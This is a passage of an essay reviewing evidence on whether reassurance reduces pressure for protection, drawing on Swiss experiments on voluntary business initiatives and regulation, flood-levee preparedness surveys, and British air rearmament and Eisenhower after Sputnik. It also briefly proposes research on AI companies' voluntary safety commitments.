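Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, tested whether the credibility of voluntary initiatives affects support for regulation. They asked a representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland about the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal due to go to a national referendum. It sought to put a strict and binding version of United Nations principles on business and human rights into the Swiss constitution (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022, *Public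 demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*). About 60 percent of respondents initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives by business reduced this support, but only credible ones reduced it substantially.

This is how the listener in the flood example ought to behave. It also counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that any soothing statement lowers pressure. But people can misjudge credibility. A company that cannot improve its safeguards may be able to make them look more credible, and support for regulation will then fall even though the safeguards are no better.

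Kim and colleagues describe an effect of 3 points as too small to matter much in practice. That is fair for most legislation, which depends on far more than opinion polls, but even a small fall in support could have decided a referendum as close as the Swiss one. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters supported the initiative, which failed because it also needed a majority of the cantons.

If a credible promise lowers support for regulation, evidence that the promise is empty should restore it. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss people of voting age. A third of them read only an account by companies, either supermarkets that were cutting plastic packaging or car importers that were offering more electric vehicles. The companies called themselves pioneers and promised substantial results soon, which makes the text closer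 to official reassurance than anything in the Stanford experiments. Another third read the same kind of account and a magazine-style extract that accused the companies of exaggerating. The rest formed a comparison group and read a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure.

Participants who read the accusation rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the comparison group did, a difference of about two fifths of a standard deviation. They were also less likely to think that protecting the environment was in the companies' own interest. But their support for compulsory reports, and for laws to cut the use of disposable products and of petrol and diesel cars, did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. They favoured compulsory reports 0.16 points more than people who had read only the companies' account, a difference of borderline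 significance.

The average effect combines different responses from the left and the right. Participants on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after they read the companies' account. The accusation then restored most of the lost support. Among participants on the right, the companies' account raised support slightly but not significantly, and the accusation raised it further, in some cases significantly. The left's response fits the pre-emption model, which predicts that support will fall after the promise and recover after the exposure. The comparison between left and right is exploratory because Kolcava could randomly assign what people read but not their politics.

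In the plastics case, many participants already wanted strict regulation, so an accusation could not raise support much further. Kolcava also suggests that people may hold firm opinions about familiar subjects. Both explanations imply that exposing a hollow promise will raise support more where people have not yet made up their minds.

### What may explain the disagreement

Differences in how many companies acted explain some of the conflict. Coca-Cola and Walmart each acted alone, and officials in the Stanford experiments barely changed their views when only half of an industry acted, so a single company would probably change them even less. On this reading, a company acting alone can do little to reduce support for a law and may slightly increase it by drawing attention to the problem, while an entire industry acting together can reduce support.

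That does not explain the failed replication, in which the whole industry took part and support still hardly fell. The years between the experiments may have mattered, because publicity about companies' environmental efforts had become common by the time Kim and colleagues ran theirs. People who already assume that companies are doing something will learn little from being asked to imagine it. Differences between the samples may also have mattered, or the original experiments may have overestimated the effect. The Stanford team's 2018 repetition makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same researchers ran it with the same questions. Until an independent group reproduces the drop, the safer estimate is near the lower end, a few points at most among ordinary voters.

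The type of law probably matters too. Voluntary action should reduce support most when it makes the proposed law look unnecessary, and least when it makes the law look easy to obey. A ban on plastic containers may seem excessive once most of them are recycled voluntarily, because recycling is an alternative to a ban. A bottle deposit can work alongside a company's recycling pledge and might even help the company fulfil it. In Dana and Nadler's experiments, the law would have required exactly what the company had already agreed to do, so the announcement showed that the law was practical.

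None of the later experiments repeated the work on officials, who may matter more than voters for most legislation. The public seldom has an opinion on a technical rule, while an official who decides that an industry is handling a problem can abandon the proposal before anyone else hears of it. The drop of 9 to 15 points for programmes that included a whole industry therefore deserves more weight than the small number of studies would suggest, though it rests on one team's work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments reveal little about whether voluntary action makes companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or whether it persuades activists to put pressure on companies instead of campaigning for laws.

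### What regulators and voters did

Regulators' actions, as well as survey answers, can show whether officials relax oversight when companies adopt voluntary measures. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, in which companies agreed to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme aimed to reduce total releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that regulators inspected participating companies less often afterwards.

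Inspecting participants less may still have been sensible, since if they were polluting less, inspectors could find more violations elsewhere. Companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that would have reduced their inspections anyway. The result also concerns how strictly officials enforced existing law, something they can change quietly and easily. It doesn't show that the programme prevented a new law.

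In 1995 German industry associations declared that they would make special efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and the government put aside plans for new regulation and an energy tax that would have affected them. The order of events fits the idea that the promise pre-empted regulation, and the promise and the concession were openly linked. But the tax had powerful opponents who might have stopped it anyway, so the promise may have given the government a respectable reason to drop a measure it could not easily have passed. The concession was also temporary. A new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and introduced an ecological tax reform the following year, with reduced rates for manufacturers. At most, the declaration delayed the tax and perhaps softened it.

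However, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) found that support for regulation did not fall when voters could take voluntary action themselves. In an experiment with 2,051 Swiss people shortly before a referendum on a climate law, they gave some participants the opportunity to invest in a climate-conscious fund. Real voting and investment patterns across Switzerland were consistent with the result. This makes it less likely that voluntary action reduces support for regulation merely by giving people the sense that someone has done something. Support might still fall when a whole industry promises to solve the problem for them.

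### "You can protect yourself" and "we have protected you"

Public messages about danger often include comfort, but only some of it is what critics mean by reassurance. "The building's sprinklers are adequate" may reduce anxiety, and it also gives people a reason to do less, because it implies that somebody else has already acted. "A smoke alarm will give you time to get out" may reduce anxiety too, but it doesn't give people that reason, because it implies that their own action will work.

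Fear appeals are messages that warn of a danger in order to change behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on them, with more than 27,000 participants in total. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. So officials can increase preparedness by giving people confidence in a precaution as well as warning them of the danger.

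These findings mostly concern personal behaviour, often related to health, and not demand for laws. Kolcava's supermarket experiment suggests that the two can respond differently. Participants who read that supermarkets were reducing plastic waste rated consumers' responsibility for the problem 0.31 points lower on the seven-point scale than the comparison group did. Those who also read the accusation rated it 0.42 points higher. The companies' claim to be dealing with the problem thus made people feel less need to act themselves, while doubts about the claim made them feel more. Kolcava suggests that the people who felt more responsible may have planned to shop differently instead of demanding a law, which could help explain why the accusation did not raise support for regulation.

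Telling people they can protect themselves might therefore lead them to stock emergency supplies but press the government less for a better flood wall. Heeb and colleagues found no such trade-off for climate investments, so it isn't inevitable. Researchers could miss it if they measured only household behaviour or only support for public spending.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether voluntary safety commitments by AI companies change support for AI regulation. The environmental results offer some guidance, but their effect sizes shouldn't be assumed to hold for AI. People have decades of experience with plastic waste and pollution laws, while many have no settled view of which AI rules they want. That could make their opinions easier to move in either direction. But Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids for a similar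 reason and still found a change of only a few points.

The breadth of a voluntary commitment may be especially important in this case. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a joint commitment could include nearly all of them and closely resemble a law. The officials in the Stanford experiments responded most strongly to that kind of programme. Yet if one developer's model can cause a catastrophe, a commitment that leaves out a single company may provide little protection, and the public would be right to keep asking for a law.

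A useful experiment would randomly vary whether one developer or all of them made a safety commitment, and whether evidence of compliance came from the companies or from outside testers. It would need a commitment that companies had actually made, since asking people to assume a promise is true removes the question of whether they believe it. It should also ask about a specific bill and include legislators or their staff as well as voters. Researchers could then tell some participants that a company had weakened its commitment and see whether their support for the bill recovered.

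## Surveys: do people protected by public defences prepare less?

In the experiments on voluntary measures, participants said what governments should require of companies. Flood researchers study what households have done for themselves, such as buying insurance, storing sandbags or planning where to go if the water rises. These studies involve real dangers and defences, but researchers cannot choose which towns get a flood wall or which residents trust the mayor.

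### From Gilbert White to the levee paradox

The geographer Gilbert White studied floods in the United States in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). *Insurance, Public Assistance, and Household Flood Risk Reduction* (Hanger, Linnerooth-Bayer and colleagues, 2017) cites White's study as one of its sources for the levee effect.

Later writers have also called it the "levee paradox" and the "safe development paradox", according to *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (2018), a study of the Australian town of Lismore. One of them, Burby, argued in 2006 that development behind levees had increased the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Another, Smith, suggested that small, frequent floods keep a community practised at dealing with floods. If so, a levee that stops small floods may leave people without the skills they need in a large one.

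Some of these writers also describe a cycle in which communities demand a higher levee each time the old one fails. Household surveys test only part of the critics' claim, because people who do less to prepare may still demand more protection from the government.

Hydrologists have since built the argument into computer models of how towns and rivers affect each other. These models often assume that people become less aware of the risk as their memory of the last flood fades. Mondino, Scolobig and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal survey data for diversifying temporal dynamics in flood risk modelling*, point out that few researchers have tested this by surveying the same place more than once. Most of the evidence comes from one-off surveys.

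### Trust in the authorities

Papagiannaki, Kotroni and colleagues (2019), in *How awareness and confidence affect flood-risk precautionary behavior of Greek citizens*, analysed 1,855 responses to a questionnaire on a popular Greek weather website. Visitors chose whether to answer, and 68 percent of respondents were men. The measure of trust combined opinions on whether the local authorities' preventive measures were adequate and whether inefficient state measures had contributed to past floods. Trust measured this way is close to the belief that official reassurance tries to create, but the analysis doesn't include whether officials had given any reassurance.

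The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several links at once, such as those from trust to worry and from worry to preparedness. People who trusted the authorities more worried less about floods, and people who worried less had taken fewer precautions and were less willing to pay for new ones.

Worry and perceived risk accounted for the whole link between trust and willingness to pay, but for much less of the link between trust and the precautions people had already taken. For those precautions, trust had a direct effect of −0.50 in the model and an effect through worry of only −0.05, so about nine tenths of the association did not run through worry. This fits poorly with the idea that people stop preparing because trust calms them.

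Timing may be part of the reason. The survey measured worry in 2016, but some respondents had probably bought their flood barriers years earlier, perhaps after seeing the authorities fail. The directions of the effects are also more reliable than their sizes. Papagiannaki and colleagues describe the effects as standardised, yet some are close to 1 even though no two variables in the study had a correlation as high as 0.40.

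Seebauer and Babcicky (2017), in *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, compared trust in local government, in neighbours, and in volunteers in services such as fire brigades and mountain rescue. They distributed questionnaires with municipal newspapers in ten Austrian municipalities and received 2,007 valid replies, a response rate of 12.8 percent. Local authorities helped promote the survey, so people who distrusted them may have been less likely to take part.

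The table shows how strongly trust in each group predicted several responses, holding trust in the other two groups constant. A figure of −0.41 means that households with trust one standard deviation higher gave answers 0.41 standard deviations lower.

| Response | Trust in local government | Trust in volunteers | Trust in neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived flood risk in the municipality | −0.41 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
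| Reliance on public protection | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Wishful thinking | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intention to take protective measures | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

People who trusted their local government thought floods less of a risk and relied far more on public protection, but their intention to protect their own homes was hardly any lower. The figure of 0.81 for the link between trust and reliance partly reflects an overlap between the two, because trusting the council partly means believing that it will protect people from floods. Trust in all three groups together explained 63 percent of the variation in reliance on public protection but only 2.7 percent of the variation in intention. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that trust affects what people believe about floods than that it affects what they do.

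Trust in volunteers was associated with a higher perceived risk and a slightly stronger intention to act, so trusting somebody doesn't in itself make people complacent. Seebauer and Babcicky presume that the difference arises because local governments play down the danger and assure residents that public measures will protect them, while volunteers talk about emergencies they have seen.

If that is right, the study is evidence about reassurance itself. But Seebauer and Babcicky did not record what anyone said, and the groups' different jobs could explain the results equally well, even if officials had never reassured anyone about floods. Local government is responsible for public flood protection, so trusting it partly means trusting the dams, whereas volunteers arrive when the dams have not been enough.

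### Feeling protected and being informed

Hanger and colleagues asked more directly about defences. In the summer of 2015 a survey company telephoned 1,849 people in flood-prone parts of Austria, England and Romania. Interviewers asked whether respondents felt protected by large public flood works and what they had done to protect their own homes. The researchers separated structural measures, such as waterproof windows, from cheaper preparations, such as emergency plans and sandbags.

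People who felt protected by public works were 8 percentage points less likely to have made any of the cheaper preparations. People who had received public information about reducing their risk were 11 points more likely to have made them. Those who had received money or materials from public authorities were 9 points more likely.

The 8-point figure may be too low. Hanger and colleagues adjusted for how likely respondents thought flood damage was. If public works discourage preparation by making damage seem unlikely, that adjustment removes part of the effect. The interviewers also ended the call when someone reported no flood risk, which excluded anyone whom a dam or a mayor had convinced that they faced none.

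However, the association was not significant in Romania, and there was no significant link between feeling protected and having structural measures across the three countries combined. The paper gives conflicting accounts of that link within Austria. Nearly 70 percent of Austrians felt protected by public works, more than in the other two countries, yet Austrians were also the most likely to have structural measures. Hanger and colleagues suggest this may be because more Austrians build their own homes and can more easily include such measures from the start.

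Moral hazard doesn't explain the results well either. Insured households were 9 percentage points more likely than uninsured ones to have made the cheaper preparations, although they had less to lose from a flood.

The results for public information show that official communication does not necessarily reduce preparedness. Most of the information came from local authorities, and in Seebauer and Babcicky's survey, people who trusted local authorities tended to perceive less risk. But the information was advice on protecting a house, like the messages that worked in the fear-appeal experiments, rather than reassurance about the town's defences. Some respondents may also have looked for the information because they had already decided to act.

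### Lismore and Launceston

The Australian town of Lismore completed a levee around its business district in 2005. The levee could keep out floods up to the size expected once in ten years, and its designers also meant it to give businesses three or four more hours to evacuate.

In 2002, 97 percent of 73 businesses surveyed in the town had a plan for floods. In late 2016 and early 2017, researchers telephoned another 50 businesses and found that 80 percent had one. About a third of respondents thought preparation was less important than before the levee, though only 9 percent thought it unnecessary. In March 2017, a flood overtopped the levee for the first time. Five months later, one in six businesses had reportedly not reopened.

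If both samples were representative, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the fall from 97 to 80 percent. But the first survey took place a year after floodwater entered the business district, and the second about 15 years after the flood. Plans might have lapsed even without a levee. The first survey was also face to face, and the second was by telephone.

Official reassurance also doesn't easily explain the apparent decline in preparedness behind the new wall, because the council and the State Emergency Service were using brochures, signs and public meetings to urge businesses to keep their flood plans up to date. The researchers think preparedness might have fallen further without these efforts, but they had no comparison town to test this.

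Launceston, in Tasmania, has had levees since the 1960s. They now protect about 3,000 homes and businesses, and a flood of the size expected once in 200 years would overtop them. In 2021 researchers sent a survey to every address behind the levees and received 540 replies. Only 15 percent of respondents correctly identified the level of protection, and 63 percent thought the levees would hold in floods that would in fact overtop them. Eleven percent had a written emergency plan, and 41 percent said they had flood insurance.

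This looks like the levee effect, but the researchers found no strong evidence that people who overestimated the levees were less prepared than those who understood them. Knowing that floodwater could enter the building also did not significantly predict having insurance or a written plan, though the result for plans was close to the usual threshold for significance.

The Launceston findings count against a simple version of the argument, that correcting people's beliefs about the levees would make them prepare. They don't show that the levees had no effect, because everyone in the survey lived or worked behind them. If the levees had made the whole district complacent, comparing respondents with each other would not reveal it. The survey also had limited power to detect differences, because only about one respondent in nine had a written plan.

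The headline figures overstate the difference between the towns. In Lismore, 80 percent of businesses had a plan but only 37 percent had written it down, compared with 21 percent of businesses in Launceston. Lismore's businesses also had more reason to prepare, because their levee protected them only from much smaller floods.

### When preparing less makes sense

A household behind a good levee may prepare less because it is safer. Suppose a shop can spend $500 a year on raised shelves, staff drills and an up-to-date plan, which would save $20,000 of stock in a flood. If water enters the shop once every 10 years on average, these preparations save $2,000 a year. Behind a levee that only a 1-in-200-year flood can overtop, they save $100 a year, less than they cost. Even if the rarer flood were deeper and the preparations saved twice as much, the shop would still lose money on them.

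By this reasoning, a Lismore shop that abandoned its plan was probably making a mistake, while a Launceston shop without one might not have been. Skipping preparations that save lives is harder to justify. Deciding how to evacuate takes very little effort, and about 35 percent of respondents in Launceston said they would need help in a flood.

None of these surveys compared each household's preparations with its actual danger closely enough to tell justified confidence from complacency. Data protection laws prevented Hanger and colleagues from determining the flood risk at individual addresses.

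Past floods can also create a link between trust and preparedness. Antonopoulos and Jansen (2026), in *Trust in flood protection*, a Tinbergen Institute working paper, used three rounds of surveys of 2,272 Dutch homeowners between 2021 and 2024. About 85 percent of responses expressed high trust in the country's dikes. Homeowners with flood damage to their property were 18.2 percentage points less likely to trust the dikes, though only about 50 responses came from this group. Those with damage from heavy rain were 4.2 points less likely to trust them, and the difference was similar when Antonopoulos and Jansen compared the same people's answers over time.

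Antonopoulos and Jansen did not measure homeowners' preparations. But if flood damage lowers trust and also prompts people to prepare, trusting households will be less prepared even when trust has no effect on preparation.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 households, 200 have flooded. Among those 200, 60 percent trust the authorities and 50 percent have prepared. Among the other 800, 80 percent trust the authorities and 20 percent have prepared. Within each group, people who trust the authorities are exactly as likely to have prepared as people who don't. Yet across all 1,000 households, 25 percent of those who trust the authorities have prepared, compared with 30 percent of those who don't. A researcher who ignored past floods would wrongly conclude that trust reduces preparedness.

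This is a concern for the Austrian survey. Seebauer and Babcicky found that people who had experienced a flood or lived in a flood zone trusted local government less, but they did not include either factor in their models of how trust affects behaviour. Papagiannaki and colleagues and Hanger and colleagues adjusted for flood experience, so the concern applies less to their results. Their adjustments still cannot rule out other differences between people. For example, someone who studies flood maps before buying a pump may discover weaknesses in the public defences and trust the authorities less as a result.

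### Separating the wall from the statement

A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, can at least show whether trust changed before preparedness did. Mondino and colleagues ran one in Negrar, an Italian municipality near Verona, after a flash flood in September 2018. They interviewed 146 residents in February 2019 and 84 of them again a year later. In the meantime, the municipality had begun building a channel to divert floodwater and had held public meetings about the flood.

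Trust in the local administration's flood protection rose sharply, with the odds of a resident giving a higher rating almost four times as great in the second round. Yet residents did not, on average, see floods as less of a threat to themselves, their homes or the town. This is evidence against the chain of effects in the Greek study, where more trust goes with less concern about floods. Mondino and colleagues suggest that official information may have kept awareness from falling, since residents also said they had learnt more from official sources.

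The study still cannot separate the effect of the defence from that of the statement, because the channel and the meetings came at the same time. It covered only one municipality, and it measured how prepared people felt, which may differ from how prepared they were. One of the researchers also presented the first round of results at a public meeting, and so became part of what the team was studying.

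Mondino and colleagues also describe a Spanish panel study, by Bodoque and colleagues, that came closer to isolating the effect of communication. Researchers surveyed residents of a town that had experienced a flash flood, ran a campaign about the risk, and surveyed residents again a month after the campaign. Those who took part in it became slightly more aware of the risk to the town as a whole, but the campaign warned people instead of reassuring them. *Public Support to Flood Risk Management* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, uses a survey of 1,980 people in the Italian Alps from before and after a major storm, and the storm was the main change between interviews.

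A water authority could isolate the effect of reassurance by randomly assigning neighbourhoods behind the same levee to receive different letters. One letter would say that the levee meets its design standard and is adequate. Another would give the same facts and add that a larger flood would overtop the levee. A third would be about an unrelated subject, such as water bills. Randomising by neighbourhood instead of by household would make neighbours less likely to see each other's different letters.

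Every statement would have to be true, and the authority should send everyone the full information when the study ended. Researchers could check insurance records and registrations for flood warnings, which are more reliable than people's accounts of their preparations. They could also test whether reassurance reduces demand for public defences, which none of these flood surveys measured, by counting how many residents in each group signed a petition for a higher levee. If the authority were building new levees in stages, it could repeat the experiment before and after each stage to test whether a statement has more effect when people can see a new wall.

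The existing surveys suggest that the experiment would have to be very large. Suppose the reassuring letter made 20 more households in every 100 feel protected. Even if the whole 8-point difference that Hanger and colleagues found were causal, only 1.6 fewer households in every 100 would prepare. If 40 percent would otherwise have prepared, researchers would need nearly 15,000 households in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, and more if they randomised by neighbourhood. Detecting the change in feeling would take only about 90 households in each group if half already felt protected. A survey of a few thousand homes could therefore show whether reassurance makes people feel safer, but could easily miss a real effect on what they do.

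## Archives: British air defence in the 1930s and the American missile gap

The archives are open for both cases, so historians can study whether reassurance changed what each government spent, a question on which household surveys provide little evidence. They can also compare what leaders said about a rival's strength with what the rival really had.

In 1934 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that Britain would stay ahead of Germany in the air. Six months later he admitted his forecast had been wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower told Americans that their side was still stronger, and he was broadly right. Britain did not slow its rearmament and Americans did not stop worrying, so reassurance does not reliably lower pressure for preparedness.

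### Baldwin's assurance of November 1934

On 28 November 1934 Winston Churchill, then a Conservative MP outside the government, asked the House of Commons to declare that Britain's defences, especially in the air, were no longer adequate. According to Hansard (1934), the official record of Parliament, he expected the German air force to be at least as strong as Britain's within a year, nearly 50 percent stronger by the end of 1936, and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He had sent Baldwin his main points in advance and challenged him to correct them.

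Baldwin led the Conservatives, the largest party in the coalition government. He answered that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft and that its real strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe. He estimated that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 percent in a year's time. He saw no ground for "undue alarm", although he also spoke of "very grave anxiety" about the future.

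MPs had no way to check the comparison. Baldwin put Britain's first-line strength, meaning the aircraft in squadrons ready to fight, at 880 worldwide and just under 690 at home. His German figure also included reserves and training aircraft. To compare like with like, an MP needed either Germany's first-line strength, which the Foreign Secretary, John Simon, said the government could not work out, or the size of Britain's reserves, which Baldwin preferred not to give. A critic also disputed the British figure, claiming in a House of Lords debate the following May that the properly calculated first-line figure was 460, not 880 (Hansard, 1935).

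In the Commons, the assurance had much of the effect that critics of reassurance would expect. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, called the speech very reassuring. Morgan Jones, speaking for Labour, was glad that Baldwin had toned down Churchill's picture. The Liberal Archibald Sinclair said that Baldwin had shown Britain to be far from defenceless, and promised that when ministers presented their military budgets in February, he would demand proof that any increase was needed. Sinclair also overstated the assurance, saying within about an hour that Baldwin had predicted a 50 percent margin for 1936, when Baldwin had predicted it for November 1935.

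Churchill withdrew his proposal, so MPs never voted on whether the defences were adequate. They voted only on a Labour motion regretting the increase in armaments, which lost by 276 to 35.

Yet Baldwin used the same speech to announce faster rearmament. In July the government had promised 42 new squadrons over five years. He now said that 25 squadrons would form in 1935 and 1936, adding about 300 first-line aircraft, and that the Air Ministry expected to order 80 to 90 percent more aircraft the next year. The speech did not persuade everyone that Britain was safe. *Hushed House Hears Mr. Baldwin* (1934), a report in New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper, said it was widely thought after the debate that Britain had no alternative to a large aircraft construction programme.

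### The admission of error

The government continued to give assurances in 1935. In March, according to the same critic in the Lords, the Under-Secretary of State for Air said that Britain was still substantially ahead of Germany in the air and would remain ahead in November. Less than two weeks later, Adolf Hitler told Simon that Germany had reached air parity with Britain, and Simon reported the claim to the Commons on 3 April.

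On 22 May Baldwin told the Commons that he had no reason to doubt his November figure for the aircraft Germany already had. But he said his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong" (*British Decision*, another New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past). The government announced a much larger programme the same day. TIME's *Great Britain* (1935) reported that it would give Britain about 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937, up from 580.

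The table shows the main statements alongside the expansion of the Royal Air Force (RAF). Historians know the programmes of July 1934, May 1935 and early 1936 as Schemes A, C and F.

| Date | What the government said | RAF expansion |
|---|---|---|
| July 1934 | Britain needs a larger air force | 42 new squadrons over five years |
| November 1934 | Britain will be nearly 50 percent ahead in a year | 25 squadrons to form in 1935 and 1936 |
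| May 1935 | The November forecast was wrong | About 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937 |
| March 1936 | All three services need large increases | About 1,750 first-line aircraft at home by March 1939 |
| November 1936 | Progress is reasonably satisfactory | 80 home squadrons formed of the 124 due by March 1937 |

German records have since shown that Hitler's claim was a boast. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts the new German air force at 1,888 aircraft of all types in early 1935. That is well above Baldwin's upper figure for the previous November, but many were trainers or converted transports, and far fewer were ready to fight. Churchill also overstated German air strength when he called German ascendancy in the air "already a fact" in a speech of 2 May 1935 (International Churchill Society, 1935).

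Baldwin may therefore have been less mistaken about the balance in early 1935 than his admission suggested. His larger error was underestimating how fast Germany was building. He told the Commons in July 1936 that neither he nor his advisers had anticipated this speed, and he denied having ignored their warnings. Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985) broadly supports him. Wark found that British intelligence underestimated the growth of the German air force until about 1936 and exaggerated its strength afterwards.

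If Baldwin was repeating his advisers' honest estimate, he differs from an official who hides a known weakness. But believing him was no safer, because a speaker's credibility depends on whether he can detect a weakness as well as on whether he would admit it.

### Did the assurance delay rearmament?

Churchill charged that the government had lost years in which it could have rearmed. The order of events gives his charge some support, since the government announced its largest increase so far on the day it withdrew the November forecast. The May programme was meant to add about 920 aircraft in 22 months, or about 42 a month. If the government could have started it in November instead, the six-month delay would have left Britain with about 250 fewer aircraft.

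However, the admission did not cause the expansion. On 17 May, five days before Baldwin spoke, The Spectator (1935) called it "pretty certain" that he would announce a large increase. News of German growth, including Hitler's claim, led to both the admission and the new programme. The November assurance might still have delayed a decision during the winter, but the Cabinet's best-known arguments over rearmament in these years were about money and priorities, not what Baldwin had told Parliament.

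Rearmament had also begun before the assurance. In July 1934, Baldwin defended the first programme against an opposition motion, recorded in Hansard, that condemned it as unnecessary and dangerous. In November, he described the faster timetable as already approved, and Churchill's proposal had been on the order paper for many days by then. The pressure may therefore have worked before Baldwin said anything to reduce it.

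The Treasury limited what any minister could promise. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, cut the total that the government's defence planners had requested. Most of the cut fell on the army, while the air force got more home squadrons than the planners had proposed. George Peden argued in *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979) that Treasury control forced the services to choose priorities, and that shortages of factories and skilled workers later limited rearmament as much as money did. On this view, Britain would have rearmed slowly even if Baldwin had sounded more alarmed.

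Many voters also wanted disarmament. At the time of the November debate, volunteers were going door to door with the Peace Ballot, an unofficial referendum on disarmament and the League of Nations. Jones told the Commons that the early answers overwhelmingly favoured reducing armaments and abolishing military aircraft. But both questions specified international agreement, so a "yes" did not mean the voter wanted Britain to be weaker than Germany.

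Baldwin had not always been reassuring, either. In November 1932 he warned that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through", as the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) recounts.

That warning may have weakened the case for defences more than the later reassurance did. Jones cited it in 1934 to argue that more aircraft would not make Britain safe. Churchill complained in the same debate that extreme claims about bombing discouraged reasonable precautions by making the problem seem insoluble, which fits the research on fear appeals. In early 1935 British scientists showed that radio waves could detect aircraft. This discovery led to the radar system that helped fighters intercept German bombers in 1940, but the work was secret, so it could not reassure voters that defence was possible.

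### The exchange of November 1936

Churchill renewed his attack on 12 November 1936, by which time Baldwin was prime minister. Hansard records that Churchill used the government's own figures to measure its progress. Britain had 53 home squadrons at the end of March and 80 in November. To keep its promise of 124 by the following March, the government would have to form 44 more in 20 weeks, after forming only 27 in the previous 32. Even with all 12 aircraft in every existing squadron, Britain would have had 960 at home. Churchill said Germany had at least 1,500.

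Baldwin replied that this estimate was "definitely too high" but that he could not give exact figures. He said he was "reasonably satisfied" with progress and asked MPs for a measure of trust. Most later historians agree that Churchill's figures for German first-line strength were too high. But his figures for the British squadrons showed that the RAF was well behind its own timetable, regardless of Germany's strength.

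Baldwin attributed the delay largely to a decision to order new types of aircraft in bulk before testing of the first models was complete. He said the government could have had more aircraft sooner by ordering existing types, but that they would have made a less effective force. This is a serious defence, because the designs of those years included the Hurricane and the Spitfire, the fighters Britain relied on in 1940, and a bigger programme in 1934 would have included many biplanes that were obsolete before the war.

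But early spending could also have paid for factories and trained mechanics, which would not have become obsolete when a new fighter appeared. Churchill argued that a couple of million pounds spent on machine tools and other preliminary work before the election of November 1935 would have saved more than nine months. Baldwin's own remarks in 1934 also support this argument. He said that it took about three years to train an aircraft mechanic and 12 months to teach a pilot military flying.

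In the same speech Baldwin explained, with what he called "appalling frankness", why he had not sought rearmament earlier. He recalled the Fulham by-election of October 1933, which the government lost to Labour, and blamed the defeat entirely on pacifist feeling. He said that if he had told the country then that Germany was rearming and that Britain must do the same, nothing would have made the loss of an election more certain.

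Churchill made this passage notorious. In the index to *The Gathering Storm* (1948), the first volume of his war memoirs, an entry under Baldwin reads "confesses putting party before country". The political scientist Reginald Bassett replied the same year that Churchill had misread the speech, because Baldwin was describing a hypothetical election in 1933 or 1934, not the one he won in 1935. The text supports Bassett, since Baldwin dated the pacifist mood to 1933 and 1934 and said that the 1935 election had given him a mandate to rearm.

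On either reading, Baldwin's account reverses the critics' claim, because he said that low public demand had made him cautious. The account was also convenient for a politician defending his record, and some evidence counts against it. His party's conference in October 1933 unanimously recorded its "grave anxiety" about imperial defence and offered to bear the taxes. The next month an MP asked the Commons to urge the early completion of a home air force that governments had been postponing since 1923. Historians have also found that housing and unemployment influenced the Fulham vote, so the result was a poor measure of opinion on defence.

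Baldwin also reassured voters during the 1935 campaign that rearmament would be modest, promising "no great armaments". Churchill quoted this back to him a year later. The promise may have helped Baldwin win a mandate for rearmament, but it also made larger requests harder to justify. External events helped him justify the much larger programme of March 1936. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland the week Baldwin presented it, and TIME called Hitler's treaty-breaking "definitely a godsend" to Baldwin.

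Martin Gilbert, Churchill's official biographer, put the stronger case against the government in *The Prophet of Truth* (1976). He showed that several officials shared Churchill's alarm and secretly gave him information, which makes it harder to excuse ministers on the ground that nobody in government saw the danger. But this doesn't show that ministers failed to act on the danger because of the assurance of November 1934. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the assurance gave opponents of rearmament a useful argument for a few months while the programme continued to grow.

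### Eisenhower after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957, about six weeks after its first full-range test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". In a televised address on 7 November, he conceded that the Soviet Union was ahead in satellites and probably in some kinds of missile, but said that the free world's overall military strength was distinctly greater than the communist countries'.

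On the same day he heard a much darker assessment from a committee he had appointed. The committee, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might destroy, on the ground, most of the bombers the United States relied on to retaliate. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, at a time when the whole defence budget was about $45 billion a year. It also recommended increasing the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600.

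Eisenhower rejected most of the spending the report recommended and kept the report secret, but the *Washington Post* published its main warnings in December. Readers learned that the president had declared the country strong while holding a report in which his advisers described it as dangerously exposed. This gave them reason to think he would have called it strong whatever his advisers told him. Because he refused to release the report, readers had to judge it from leaks.

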